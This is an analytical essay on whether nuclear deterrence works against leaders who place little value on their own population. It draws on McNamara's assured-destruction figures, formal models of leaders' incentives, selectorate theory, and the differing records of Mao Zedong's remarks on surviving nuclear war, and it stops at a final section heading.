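# Deterrence when one side places little value on its own population

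## How threatening a population is meant to restrain its government

Nuclear deterrence is the use of nuclear threats to discourage a government from doing something, above all from starting a nuclear war. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each kill a large part of the other's population within hours. The usual explanation of why neither attacked is that each government expected that tens of millions of its own people would die if it did. But that prospect restrains a government only if its leaders would mind losing those people.

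### Punishment, denial and hostages

Deterrence works by changing what someone expects to follow from an act. Schaub (2009), in *When Is Deterrence Necessary?*, describes an adversary that compares the expected value of defying a demand with that of complying, weighting each outcome by its probability. A threat succeeds when it makes defiance worse than compliance.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens pain or loss in return, without changing the act's chance of success. A bank's walls and armed guards deter robbers by denial, while the threat of prison deters them by punishment. The distinction is part of the theory Snyder set out in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Yamashita uses it in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War* to analyse how NATO planned to hold off a Soviet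 invasion.

Countervalue targeting means aiming at cities and industry, while counterforce targeting means aiming at military forces, such as missile silos, bomber bases and submarines in port. A counterforce strike can reduce the damage the enemy can do next. A countervalue strike in retaliation mostly can't, so any benefit comes from threatening it beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, pointed out that a hundred million Soviet deaths would be useless for stopping a Soviet attack, especially if they came after it.

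A threat to destroy cities makes the people in them hostages. A hostage is a person or thing that one party can harm and threatens in order to influence someone else who is supposed to value it. In one of Schelling's examples, Genghis Khan drove captive women, children and fathers ahead of his army, so that defenders would have to kill them first. In another, Caesar kept several hundred hostages from the Gallic tribes he distrusted, so he did not have to march into their country to threaten them. In most earlier wars an army had to win before it could take hostages on a large scale, because the enemy's army stood between it and the enemy's families. With nuclear missiles, each side could destroy the other's cities without defeating its forces, so whole populations became hostages in peacetime, without anyone moving them.

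### The argument in four premises

The reasoning that leads from a threatened population to a restrained government has four premises.

1. The threatener can kill a large part of the other side's population, even after suffering an attack itself.
2. The leader who decides for the other side believes that the killing will follow if they act, and that it won't if they refrain.
3. That leader would count the deaths as a loss.
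4. The loss, discounted by the leader's doubts about whether the threatener would go through with it, is larger than what the leader expects to gain by acting.

If all four hold, a leader who chooses by weighing consequences will refrain.

Strategists gave most of their attention to whether a country could carry out its threat and whether its enemy would believe it. The important text on capability is RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, in which Albert Wohlstetter argued that owning many bombs deters nobody if an enemy can destroy them on the ground. A country must be able to strike back with whatever survives. The stock example for belief, used in *Credible Commitments* and elsewhere, is the American garrison in Western Europe. Many Europeans doubted that the United States would fight a nuclear war for their sake. But a Soviet invasion would have had to kill tens of thousands of American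 soldiers, and it was hard to imagine Washington accepting those deaths without a response. The garrison therefore made the threat believable. This works only if American leaders mind American deaths, just as the main argument depends on leaders in Moscow minding Soviet deaths.

Comparing losses with gains can fail to restrain even a leader who cares a great deal about the population. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, written before the 1960s, considered ten million Russian dead as a possible standard of retaliation and found it unreliable, because in some circumstances Soviet leaders might think that waiting risked far more deaths than that, and strike first. Their concern about those deaths would be part of their reason for striking.

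The premise that the leader counts the deaths as a loss is different from the others because it concerns what the leader values. Schelling was explicit that coercion depends on the adversary's values, writing that to exploit a power to hurt, "one needs to know what an adversary treasures and what scares him". He gives the example of a car that forces its way through an intersection by threatening a collision. The threat works on other drivers because they value their cars and their limbs, but it has no effect on a vehicle with no one in it.

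Schelling also saw that the people who suffer may not be the people who decide. When German bombers attacked London in 1940, the bombs frightened Londoners, and Churchill worried that they might panic. For Churchill's own decisions, though, the raids were mainly a source of inefficiency, since they wrecked transport and kept people from work. Schelling judged that the fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce him. Similarly, Schelling thought the political target of the atomic bombs of August 1945 was the survivors in Tokyo rather than the dead of Hiroshima. In both cases, violence against a city could change policy only if someone in the capital cared about it, or about something that followed from it.

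Suppose a leader values a conquest at 10 units, values the loss of the country's cities at minus 100, and puts the chance of retaliation at one in five. The expected loss is 20, which is more than the gain of 10, so the threat deters the leader. The threatener can strengthen it by building more warheads, which might raise the loss from 100 to 130, or by looking more determined, which might raise the leader's estimate of the chance of retaliation to one in two. But if the leader puts the loss of the cities at zero, the expected loss is zero whatever the chance of retaliation. More warheads would still raise the number of deaths, but that number is multiplied by how much the leader minds each death, which the threatener's arsenal doesn't determine.

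### The assured-destruction standard

Assured destruction is the clearest case of planners working out the weapons in detail while assuming what the adversary values. Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, adopted this standard in the 1960s. It required the ability to destroy the Soviet Union as a functioning society even after a surprise attack on American forces. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction of China and Soviet Union* (2018) documents that the war-plan guidance of June 1964 included an option for striking Soviet cities along with military targets, to end the country's existence as a "viable" society. McNamara had still favoured avoiding cities a year earlier, and *Assured Destruction*, a chapter of the history *The Evolution of Nuclear Strategy*, dates his abrupt turn to 1963.

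McNamara needed numerical targets to plan forces against this objective, and the figures changed over time. *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, by budget director Kermit Gordon, gives the November 1963 version as the destruction of 150 cities, 30 percent of the Soviet population (68 million dead), 50 percent of industrial capacity, and the Soviet government and its military controls. McNamara's memorandum to Johnson of 3 December 1964, in *Intolerable Punishment to Any Industrialized Nation* (1964), gives 25 percent of the population, or 55 million people, and more than two thirds of industry. The later standard was 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry.

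He seems to have derived these figures mostly from the shape of a curve. The U.S. Department of Defense's 1964 memorandum, *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, contains estimates of what various numbers of one-megaton warheads would do to Soviet cities whose inhabitants had little shelter from fallout.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths, share of Soviet population | Loss of industrial capacity |
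|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% |
| 200 | 19% | 65% |
| 400 | 28% | 74% |
| 800 | 39% | 77% |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% |
| 1,600 | 49% | 80% |

McNamara's threshold falls between the rows for 200 and 400 warheads. Returns shrink quickly beyond 400, with another 400 warheads adding 11 percentage points of deaths and only 3 of industry. Past about 850, each additional warhead hits a town of fewer than 20,000 people. The threshold also roughly matches the share of the Soviet Union in its 150 largest cities, which held 27 percent of the population and 69 percent of industry. In American Heritage's *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Alain Enthoven, who ran the Pentagon's Systems Analysis office, later called the question of how much is enough a "flat-of-the-curve" argument, meaning that past a certain point, more money buys hardly any more destruction.

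Politics also influenced the number of missiles. Arms Control Wonk (2011) quotes McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, on the choice of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. According to Bundy, McNamara picked a number Congress would find acceptably large, when the Air Force was asking for anything from 2,400 to 10,000.

An internal critique of the Pentagon's August 1963 paper on strategic forces, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, is harsher. Its author observed that the Pentagon had justified its missile force in 1961 by the need to hit Soviet forces, in 1962 by the need to limit damage to the United States, and in 1963 by assured destruction, while the planned total stayed at around 2,000 missiles. The author expected Enthoven to answer criticism by changing the rationale and keeping the figures. According to the critique's tables, the proposed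 force of 1,200 Minutemen would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population and destroy 51 percent of industry under the Pentagon's pessimistic assumptions. By November the standard was 30 percent of the population and 50 percent of industry. The close match doesn't prove that anyone derived the requirement from the force they already wanted, but it's what one would expect if they had.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), McNamara wrote that nobody could or needed to state exactly how much destruction was enough. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* quotes Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith, who called the 20-to-25-percent figure a "judgment" by the Secretary that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted.

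The inputs to the calculation were the sizes of cities, the yield of warheads, the quality of fallout shelters and the number of missiles likely to get through. None of these inputs is a fact about Soviet leaders. *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* (Leitenberg 2026) describes the procedure as matching a roughly fixed set of large, immobile targets to the weapons available, so the result depends on the attacker's arsenal. In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara's staff carefully discussed technical, operational and strategic uncertainty. The strategic discussion covers what forces an opponent might build and what kind of attack it might launch, but not what the opponent's leaders cared about.

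In a single sentence of the same memorandum, McNamara wrote that destruction on this scale would certainly be "intolerable punishment to any industrialized nation" and should therefore deter. But the decision to launch missiles belonged to a few people in Moscow, and he assumed without argument that they would refuse to risk what their country would suffer. This is the premise about the leader's values. Payne (2012), a critic of the method, complains that it only appears to answer the question of how much is enough with mathematical precision. He quotes a typical statement of the doctrine, that no sane adversary would think any advantage worth a serious risk of the destruction of his own society. The word "sane" stands in for evidence about the adversary. Schaub similarly argues that Cold War analysts inferred whether deterrence would succeed from American capabilities and American willingness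 to use them, along with presumptions about Soviet motives, which means they checked the first two of the four premises and assumed the third.

McNamara could reasonably have defended his standard on the grounds that it set the level of destruction so high that a precise estimate of Soviet values hardly mattered. A leader who minded each death only slightly would still face a very large loss at 55 million deaths, and one who cared nothing for the people might still want to keep the country's factories. The 1963 version also listed the Soviet government and its military controls, so it covered even a leader who cared only about staying in power. In that respect it anticipated a later American move towards targets that Soviet leaders valued for themselves. The standard could therefore have deterred Soviet leaders for reasons that had little to do with the 55 million deaths. The long peace between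 the superpowers doesn't show which reason mattered, or whether Soviet leaders ever wanted to attack. Only the threat of the other losses could restrain a leader who really was indifferent to the population.

Americans were also at risk. In the 1964 memorandum, McNamara's staff estimated that 100 Soviet warheads of ten megatons each would kill about 88 million Americans, 42 percent of the population. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, McNamara called assured destruction the "very essence" of deterrence in a September 1967 speech. His critic Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute added the word "mutual", which produced the acronym MAD. "Mutual" described the damage, which would restrain both sides only if the leaders of each would count their own people's deaths as a loss. Schelling's account of the power to hurt suggests that a failure to do so on one side would not simply cancel out.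 Opposing armies can neutralise each other, but one country's pain does not lessen the other's. What follows if only one side's leader would mind the deaths?

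## What it means for a leader to place little value on a population

A leader who doesn't mind their people dying may still have reasons to avoid a war that would kill them. The leader may need the people as workers and soldiers, or expect to die in the war too. Calling a leader "indifferent" often combines three claims, any of which can be true without the others: that the leader feels nothing for the population, has no use for it, and would survive a war unharmed.

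### The deterrence inequality

Suppose a leader is thinking of seizing a neighbour's province, and another country threatens to answer by destroying the leader's cities. A leader who weighs each consequence by its probability will hold back when

G < p[(w + k)D + L]

G is what the leader expects to gain by acting rather than refraining, and p is the chance of retaliation as the leader sees it. Retaliation would kill D million people. The value weight, w, is how much the leader minds each million deaths for their own sake. Instrumental value, k, is what each million living people are worth to the leader as soldiers, workers or supporters. Direct loss, L, is what the leader personally stands to lose in the war, such as life, office, forces or control.

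Let G be 10, p one half, D 100, and k 0.1. The leader's choice then depends on w and L.

| Value weight (w) | Direct loss (L) | Expected loss | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 57.5 | Refrains |
| 0.05 | 5 | 10 | Could go either way |
| 0 | 5 | 7.5 | Acts |
| 0 | 15 | 12.5 | Refrains |

In the top row, the leader loses 1.1 for each million deaths, or 110 for a hundred million. Adding the direct loss of 5 gives 115, and the even chance of retaliation halves that to 57.5. When w falls to zero, the leader still loses 10 in labour and support and 5 personally, but the expected loss is only 7.5, which is less than the province is worth. In the bottom row, the leader cares no more about the population than before, but the war threatens more of what they personally have, perhaps because the other side has found a way to reach their bunker. This is enough to restrain them, so indifference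 to deaths does not by itself make a leader impossible to deter.

With L at 5, the threshold is w = 0.05, which is a very low value weight. Leaving aside people's usefulness, a leader with that weight would give up the province to save 300 million lives but not to save 100 million. This much concern is enough for the threat to work because the total loss has to reach 20, and usefulness and direct loss already account for 15. This supports McNamara's likely defence of assured destruction, that a leader who minded each death only slightly would still face a large loss. At his figure of 55 million deaths, the threshold rises to about 0.17, which is still low.

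By the same inequality, if w is zero and L is 5, the threatener would have to threaten more than 150 million deaths to restrain this leader, or else raise L above 10. One unit of direct loss deters this leader as much as ten million deaths, but it deters a leader with w = 1 only as much as some number of deaths below one million.

The leader's decision depends only on the relative sizes of G, w, k and L. Doubling all four leaves it unchanged, so a value weight is high or low only in relation to what the leader wants. A leader who places no value on either the population or the province does not invade.

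Treating k as a single number hides differences within the population. A ruler with too many farm labourers and too few engineers might lose far less from ten million deaths in the countryside than from one million in the capital. For a region that the ruler regards as full of rebels, k could be negative. It also depends on whether the state survives, since people the ruler values for running it, such as tax collectors, lose that value if it collapses.

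The formula leaves out anything a leader values other than lives and personal possessions. Payne (2022), in *Deterrence Is Not Rocket Science*, recalls that anthropologists studying Japan in the Second World War helped American leaders see that respecting the Emperor's position would be key to getting Japanese armies to surrender. An analyst can broaden L to include the Emperor's position, but only after learning that it matters.

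### Five things that look like indifference

A leader who defies a threat to kill a hundred million of their people may have a value weight w close to zero, but a leader with a high w may also defy the threat if some other part of the calculation differs. Payne's checklist for analysing an adversary has separate entries for determination, for where the issue ranks among the leadership's values, and for whether the leadership believes American threats. It puts tolerance of cost and tolerance of risk on the same line, although a leader can have one without the other.

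Very high stakes can make a caring leader harder to deter than an indifferent one. Imagine a blockade that will starve 60 million people but leave their government in office. Breaking it carries the same even chance of retaliation, with the same hundred million deaths and a direct loss of 5. For a leader with w = 1, saving the 60 million is worth 66, which exceeds the expected loss of 57.5, so the leader attacks. For a leader with w = 0, those people are worth only 6 as labour, less than the expected loss of 7.5, so the leader accepts the blockade. Someone who saw only the attack might well conclude that the first leader placed little value on the population. Stakes can also be domestic. Schaub counts the reactions of domestic audiences among the costs of restraint, so a leader who expects a coup if they back down has a large G even in a dispute over a worthless island.

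A leader may also care about the population but not believe the predicted death toll. If a leader with w = 1 thinks that shelters and air defences will hold deaths to five million, the expected loss is 5.25 and they go ahead for a gain of 10. Shelters make it hard for outsiders to tell this leader from an indifferent one, because building them suggests concern for the population, while defying a nuclear threat once they are finished suggests the opposite. The two leaders' responses to new evidence distinguish them better. A convincing demonstration that the shelters don't work would stop the leader who disbelieved the prediction, but would give an indifferent leader no new reason to stop beyond the lost labour.

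A leader who is confident that enough people would survive accepts the predicted number of dead, unlike a leader who disbelieves it. Suppose the leader of a country of 600 million wants the nation to continue and thinks 300 million people could rebuild it. A hundred million deaths would leave that goal intact, so this leader acts much as an indifferent one would, and we could fairly say that this leader's value weight is close to zero over that range. The two differ once the threat is large enough to end the nation, which the first leader dreads for its own sake, while the indifferent leader counts only lost labour and personal losses. Many people took Mao Zedong's remarks about surviving a nuclear war as proof of indifference, but they might also express this kind of confidence.

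The inequality also assumes that the leader treats a one-in-five chance of disaster as one fifth as bad as the disaster, but some people have more appetite for risk. Suppose retaliation has a one-in-five chance and a gambling leader gives it the weight of one in twenty-five. With w = 1 and a possible loss of 115, an ordinary leader sees an expected loss of 23 and refrains. The gambler sees 4.6 and acts, as an indifferent leader would. Telling these two apart requires a choice that involves no gamble, such as a project worth 10 that is certain to kill 50 million of the leader's own people. The gambler would refuse because the deaths count as a loss of 55, but the indifferent leader would accept because they count only as 5 in lost labour. A ruler's willingness to accept deaths known in advance, on a forced-labour canal for example, is therefore better evidence about w than their nerve in a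 crisis.

Personal safety can change a leader's decision even when their concern for the population stays the same. With w = 0.08 and L = 5, the leader in the original example expects to lose 11.5 and refrains. If a deep shelter reduces L to zero, the expected loss falls to 9 and the leader acts.

There is evidence that exposure of this kind affects politicians. *No Kin In The Game* (McGuirk, Hilger and Miller, 2023) compared members of the United States Congress who had draft-age sons with those who had daughters of the same age, during the twentieth century's wars with conscription. Having a draft-age son made a legislator 7 to 11 percentage points less likely to vote for conscription, and support recovered once the son was too old to be drafted. The comparison with daughters is a good one because a child's sex should have little to do with a politician's earlier views on war. The result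 fits a change in L, because the legislator's own family was at risk. Fathers of sons may also have thought harder about everyone's sons for a few years, which would be a temporary rise in w. Voting for a draft is also very different from deciding whether to risk a nuclear war.

An observer can therefore learn little about w from one act of defiance. Schaub notes that an analyst can explain almost any act by inventing preferences that would make it sensible, and can avoid this by requiring the same preferences to fit the actor's choices over time and in different areas. Estimating w this way means comparing decisions in which the stakes, the risk and the leader's own safety differ.

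The opposite mistake is to assume, as McNamara did, that every leader cares about their population. Payne quotes a 1969 article by McGeorge Bundy, which said that for real political leaders in Washington or Moscow, "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". In terms of the inequality, Bundy claimed that no realistic gain could match the loss of ten cities. Payne calls this mirror-imaging, the assumption that an opponent values what Americans value. He uses the point to argue for a wider range of nuclear options, but that conclusion doesn't follow directly.

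### When a leader's share of war differs from the public's

A leader can underrate the losses from a war without being unusually callous. Their position may give them a large share of the gains while other people bear most of the losses. Jackson and Morelli modeled this problem mathematically in *Political Bias and War* (2007).

Their model has two countries, each of which knows the other's strength. War destroys a fraction c of each country's wealth, and the winner also takes a fraction s of the loser's. A single decision-maker settles each country's choice. This might be a monarch, a president or, in a democracy, the median voter. Political bias, B, is that person's share of the gains from war divided by their share of the wealth at risk. A general who owns 2 percent of the country's wealth but would collect 6 percent of the spoils has a bias of 3. A leader with a bias of 1 faces gains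 and losses in the same proportion as the country as a whole. For two equally rich countries with even chances of winning, a leader wants war when

B > 1 + 2c/s

In one of Jackson and Morelli's examples, each country has wealth of 100, war destroys 10 percent of it, and the winner takes 40 percent of the loser's. A country that fights ends up with 130 if it wins and 50 if it loses. On average, it ends up with 90, a loss of 10. But a leader whose bias is above the formula's threshold of 1.5 expects to profit.

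More destructive weapons raise the threshold. If war destroyed 50 percent of each country's wealth instead of 10, a leader would need a bias above 3.5 to want it. But Jackson and Morelli prove that, at any fixed ratio of destruction to spoils, both countries will want war if both leaders' biases are large enough. Building more warheads to offset a low value weight has a similar problem. A nuclear war, however, might leave very little to seize. As s approaches zero, the threshold rises without limit, and even an extremely biased leader would see no gain in fighting.

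The two countries can also bargain. War destroys wealth, so there is always a payment that leaves two unbiased leaders both better off than fighting, if the recipient can be trusted to keep the peace. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace". In the example, an unbiased leader will pay up to 10 to avoid a war. A rival with a bias of 3 will accept 10 but no less, and one with a higher bias will want more than that, so they fight. Two leaders who both have a bias of 3 also fight, because neither prefers paying to fighting.

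Citizens who don't share their leader's bias can therefore still gain from it, so long as the other country's leader is unbiased and pays. But the bias can lead to war when nobody knows in advance how much there will be to seize. If the winner's share is 60 percent instead of 40, a leader with a bias of 3 is no longer satisfied with 10, and war follows. Choosing a leader with a bias of 2 avoids that war, but earns only 5 when the share is 40 percent.

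Promises also matter, because a payment makes its recipient stronger. In another of Jackson and Morelli's examples, a payment of 8 keeps the peace but a payment of 10 leads to war, because the larger payment raises the recipient's chance of winning from about one half to three quarters.

Bias (B) and value weight (w) are related but different. A leader with a low w bears a small share of a war's human losses, which raises B. Fear of losing office after a defeat lowers it, possibly below 1, which Jackson and Morelli allow for. So a ruler who cares nothing for the population might be more cautious about war than the public is, if the ruler personally has enough to lose.

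The main objection to the model is that B is much easier to define than to measure. Jackson and Morelli suggest estimating it from other political variables, or inferring it by fitting the model to data. But if an analyst infers that a leader was biased from the fact that they went to war, the bias can't then explain the war. Regime type is the obvious substitute, since Jackson and Morelli expect elected leaders to be less biased than dictators on average. But bias may not fall steadily as a country becomes more democratic. In the model in Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström's *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict*, leaders of both full and limited democracies risk losing power if they fail to stand up to a foreign threat, but only in a full democracy does attacking a country that isn't hostile cost the leader the median voter's support. Their data for 1816 to 2000 suggest that limited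 democracies are more aggressive than other regimes.

Jackson and Morelli also admit that they have reduced glory, power and personal ambition to a financial ratio. Taken literally, their model gives two biased leaders a reason to keep sending each other their countries' wealth, because each keeps a large share of what arrives and bears little of the loss from what leaves. They concede that this may seem contrived. Deaths fit the ratio even less well than glory does, because a country can transfer its money to another country but not the lives of its dead citizens.

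### Rulers who answer to a small group

Selectorate theory explains where much of k and L might come from. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several other political scientists developed the theory, which assumes that leaders want to stay in office. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2023) define its three groups. The residents are everyone in the country. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It may be millions of voters in a democracy and a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

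The size of the coalition affects how a leader buys support. A ruler with a billion dollars to spend can give each of 100 supporters ten million. With ten million supporters, each would get 100 dollars, and the ruler would probably do better to spend the money on roads or hospitals. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* therefore links large coalitions to effective public policy and small ones to private rewards. It adds that when the selectorate is large, current supporters have more reason to fear exclusion from the next coalition, so they stay loyal even if the ruler does less for them.

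Keeping a country out of a nuclear war is a public good because it protects the ruler's supporters and opponents alike, while a bunker for the politburo is a private good. The theory implies that a ruler with a small coalition has more reason to build the bunker and less reason to worry about people outside the coalition.

The theory doesn't depend on what the ruler feels. Even if w were zero for every leader, it would still give elected leaders a reason to protect the public. In the original example, a leader with w = 0, k = 0.1 and L = 5 acts. If that leader needed the votes of much of the population, k might be 0.2, the expected loss would be 12.5, and the leader would refrain. A threat to the population could therefore deter the same person in one office but not in another.

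Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, applied the theory to war. They argued that defeat is more likely to remove a democratic leader from office than an autocrat, so democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win and put more resources into the wars they fight. An autocrat's lower risk of removal tends to reduce the direct loss from failure, L, but L also depends on what happens to leaders after they fall. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out*, points out that most research on leaders looks only at whether they keep office, although the way they lose it strongly affects their later fate. A dictator can therefore have more to fear from a failed war than an elected leader does, even with a lower risk of losing office. To take invented figures, an elected leader who has a 60 percent chance of losing office, and would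 then retire comfortably with a loss of 10, has an expected loss of 6. A dictator who has only a 20 percent chance of losing office, but would then face prison or execution with a loss of 50, has an expected loss of 10.

The theory also applies less well to nuclear war than to ordinary defeat. Voters can punish a leader for losing a war only if elections can still be held. An attack on the scale McNamara planned might leave an elected leader with no voters to answer to and an autocrat with no coalition to reward. Both would lose everything that depended on the state, so the difference between their institutions may affect a decision about all-out war less than it affects a decision about a border conflict.

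The main objection to selectorate theory concerns its evidence. The 2003 book presenting the theory claimed that the size of the winning coalition accounts for most of the effects people attribute to democracy. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) replied that the statistical method behind this claim suffers from omitted-variable bias, which arises when an analysis leaves out a factor that affects the result and credits its influence to something else. The book's analysis removed from its measure of democracy everything that coalition size could predict, then used only the remainder as a control. Because coalition size and democracy tend to rise together, this method credited coalition size with any effect the two shared.

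In a published response, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accepted the criticism of this procedure but rejected the conclusion that coalition size doesn't matter. They ran new tests that controlled for other elements of democracy, and still defended coalition size as a predictor of public goods and private benefits. The new tests give the theory stronger support than the original ones did, but what governments provide for their people is only indirect evidence of how rulers weigh mass deaths. The dispute also concerns incentives that come with an office. Estimating w for a particular ruler requires looking at what that ruler said and did, and Mao left an unusually large record of both.

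## What Mao Zedong said about surviving nuclear war

Mao Zedong led the Chinese Communist Party and ruled China from 1949 until he died in 1976. He made his best-known remarks about nuclear war between 1946 and 1958, when the United States had atomic bombs and China was still years from its first test, in October 1964. Most of these remarks survive through other people, including interpreters, a sympathetic journalist, official editors, Red Guards and Soviet leaders who had fallen out with him. The remark about losing 300 million Chinese is the most notorious and has the weakest source.

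### The paper tiger

On 6 August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, the American journalist Anna Louise Strong interviewed Mao in Yan'an. She asked what would happen if the United States used the atomic bomb, perhaps against the Soviet Union. In the official text, *Talk with the American Correspondent Anna Louise Strong* (1946), Mao calls the bomb a "paper tiger" that American reactionaries use to scare people. He grants that it is "a weapon of mass slaughter", but insists that the people decide the outcome of a war, rather than one or two new weapons. He also calls the tsar, Hitler and his civil-war opponent Chiang Kai-shek paper tigers.

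The interpreter first translated "paper tiger" as "scarecrow", and George Hatem, a doctor in the room, corrected him, according to *China is Where I Wanted to Stay Forever* (2022), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Mao explained that a paper tiger frightens children but goes soft in the rain. Strong compiled an English transcript, which the party translated into Chinese for its members to study, and she published it in the journal *Amerasia* in April 1947. Her transcript may have smoothed his words, but there's little doubt about the gist, because Mao kept using the phrase. Peking Review (1958), an official English-language weekly, printed a collection of his statements on the subject that November.

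In the interview, Mao argued that governments without popular support were weaker than they looked, whatever weapons they had. He didn't estimate how many people a nuclear war would kill or say how much that would matter. He also doubted that one was coming soon, and described American talk of war with the Soviet Union as partly a smokescreen for dominating the countries in between. TIME reported a later conversation in which Strong suggested that the Chinese Communists had a perfect defence because their government lived scattered among the people, where no stockpile of bombs could wipe it out. Mao replied that the atomic bomb was "finished" and that only childish people believed the talk of atomic warfare.

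### Two records of a talk with Nehru

Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, visited Beijing in October 1954. Mao later claimed that he had told Nehru that half of mankind would survive a nuclear war and that socialism would inherit the world. This claim can be checked against the minutes that each government kept of the two leaders' long discussion of war on 23 October. The Wilson Center Digital Archive has both the Indian version, *Minutes of Talks with Mao Tse-tung, Beijing, 23 October 1954* (1954), and the Chinese version, *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru* (1954). Mao's interpreter, Pu Shouchang, took the Chinese notes, and their English translation is marked as not yet reviewed.

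The two accounts agree closely on Mao's argument. He said that weapons had progressed from swords to guns to atomic bombs, and that each step had killed more people but changed nothing else about war. He argued that both world wars had led to revolutions, including China's, so a third would probably set off revolutions across much of the world. He offered this as a reason for the Americans not to start such a war.

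Nehru, who was in charge of India's atomic research, objected that the new weapons were different in kind. He said a nuclear war would destroy the administrative and industrial centres of both sides, and could kill the trained people needed for rebuilding and leave no organised government to make peace. He also pointed out that Mao's reasoning implied people should try to avoid war because it was bad, but welcome it if it came because it brought revolutions.

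Mao didn't really answer that. He accepted that atomic bombs were different in quality and that chaos was possible, but said that as long as there were people, they would form governments and find a way to live. He added that it would be hard to sink all of China or all of India into the sea. According to the Chinese minutes, he then said that the dinosaurs had died out and left room for other animals and eventually for humans.

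Neither set of minutes contains the argument about half of mankind. The largest number in the Indian minutes is "tens of millions" of deaths from atomic energy, while in the Chinese minutes Mao expects hundreds of millions of casualties. In both he concludes that it would be better not to fight, because China had put all its money into its first Five-Year Plan and a war would stop construction and delay industrialisation.

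Mao may have made the argument to Nehru on another occasion. *Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's First Meeting with Nehru* (1954) records a meeting four days earlier, and on the 23rd Mao mentioned that they had left the question of war unfinished last time. There was also a banquet afterwards. Or he may have made the story starker over the next three years. In the version he eventually published, his opponent predicts the end of the human race. Nehru's position on 23 October was milder, since he thought China and India might suffer less than the industrialised countries.

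### The Finnish ambassador

On 28 January 1955, during a dangerous confrontation between China and the United States over Taiwan, Carl-Johan Sundström presented his credentials as Finland's first envoy to the People's Republic. The official text, *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955), is a Chinese summary that gives only the "main points" of what Mao told him.

Mao began with the principles that China did not want war and would strike back if anyone invaded. He then said that the United States could not use its "small stack of atom bombs" to annihilate a nation of 600 million people spread over 9.6 million square kilometres. He added that even if American bombs could blow up the earth, this would hardly matter to the universe, though it might be a major event for the solar system.

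The last remark is hard to take as Mao's considered view, although taken literally it expresses indifference even to the death of everybody. Just before making it, he had argued that China was safe because there were too many Chinese to kill, an argument that would be pointless if their survival meant nothing to him. He was also telling a diplomat, who would probably report it, that atomic threats would not work on China. *Alsop Report of Mao Tse-tung's Conversation with Finnish Ambassador* (1955), in the CIA's files, shows that an account of the conversation by the columnist Joseph Alsop had reached a National Security Council briefing in Washington by late February, though it is unknown whether Mao intended that.

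Mao also imagined what would follow if the Americans launched a third world war that lasted eight or ten years. He expected it to eliminate the ruling classes of the United States and Britain and bring most of the world under communist parties. In a war that long, armies and populations would still matter long after the first bombs. Mao seems to have been picturing the Second World War with more powerful bombs, which would have made survival look much more likely to him than it did to Nehru.

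### Moscow, November 1957

Mao made his most quoted statement on 18 November 1957, at a conference of communist parties in Moscow. The Soviet Union had just put its first two satellites into orbit, and he was in high spirits. There are two main texts of the speech. *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957) is an English translation of the Soviet record, which preserves the interpreter's Russian as the delegates heard it. *Speech at a Meeting of the Representatives* (1957) is the version Mao edited for publication.

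According to the Soviet record, Mao talked for some time about steel production and concluded that the communist countries needed fifteen years of peace, which they should do everything possible to secure. After that, nobody would dare to fight them. But he said they must always allow for the worst case, which the Chinese Politburo had discussed several times. A war might kill 900 million people, a third of the world's 2.7 billion. He thought this estimate was too low if the bombs really fell and called the prospect "very scary", but then said that it "would not be that bad even if it were a half".

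Mao's first reason was that "we did not want it, and they are imposing a war on us." This is about who would be to blame and doesn't explain why the deaths would be bearable. He explained that a few sentences later. Mao said he had told Nehru that if half of mankind died, the other half would remain, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would be socialist. He said the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years.

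Mao changed this passage a good deal for publication.

| Subject | Soviet record of the speech | Mao's edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a third of mankind | Probably an underestimate, and "very scary" | Possible, with no comment |
| Losing half | "Would not be that bad" | Possible, as the extreme case |
| The other man in the argument | Nehru, who is "more pessimistic" | An unnamed foreign statesman who thinks everyone would die |
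| Time for the population to recover | Fifty or a hundred years | "A number of years" |
| What China wants | Will stop construction and try its strength if attacked | Wants peace because construction is unfinished, but will fight if it must |
| Fearing war every day | "Nothing bad" in it | Useless if war comes anyway |

The editing of Mao's remarks only partly made him sound kinder. It removed "not that bad", but it also removed "very scary" and made the recovery he described faster. Both versions include his request for fifteen years of peace.

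The two versions in the last row have nearly opposite meanings, which suggests a problem with the Soviet record. Other discrepancies also suggest that the interpreter or the note-taker struggled. In the Soviet record, Chinese troops in Korea break through the front 311 kilometres from the 38th parallel, while in Mao's Chinese text they break through along 21 kilometres of it. The Soviet record also gives British steel production as 2 million tons instead of 20 million. Whoever made these mistakes could also have misjudged the tone of a casual phrase, and neither version preserves the Chinese words behind "not that bad". Relying on what the versions share is much safer. In both, Mao contemplates the death of half of humanity and finds consolation in a socialist world afterwards.

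### Three hundred million Chinese

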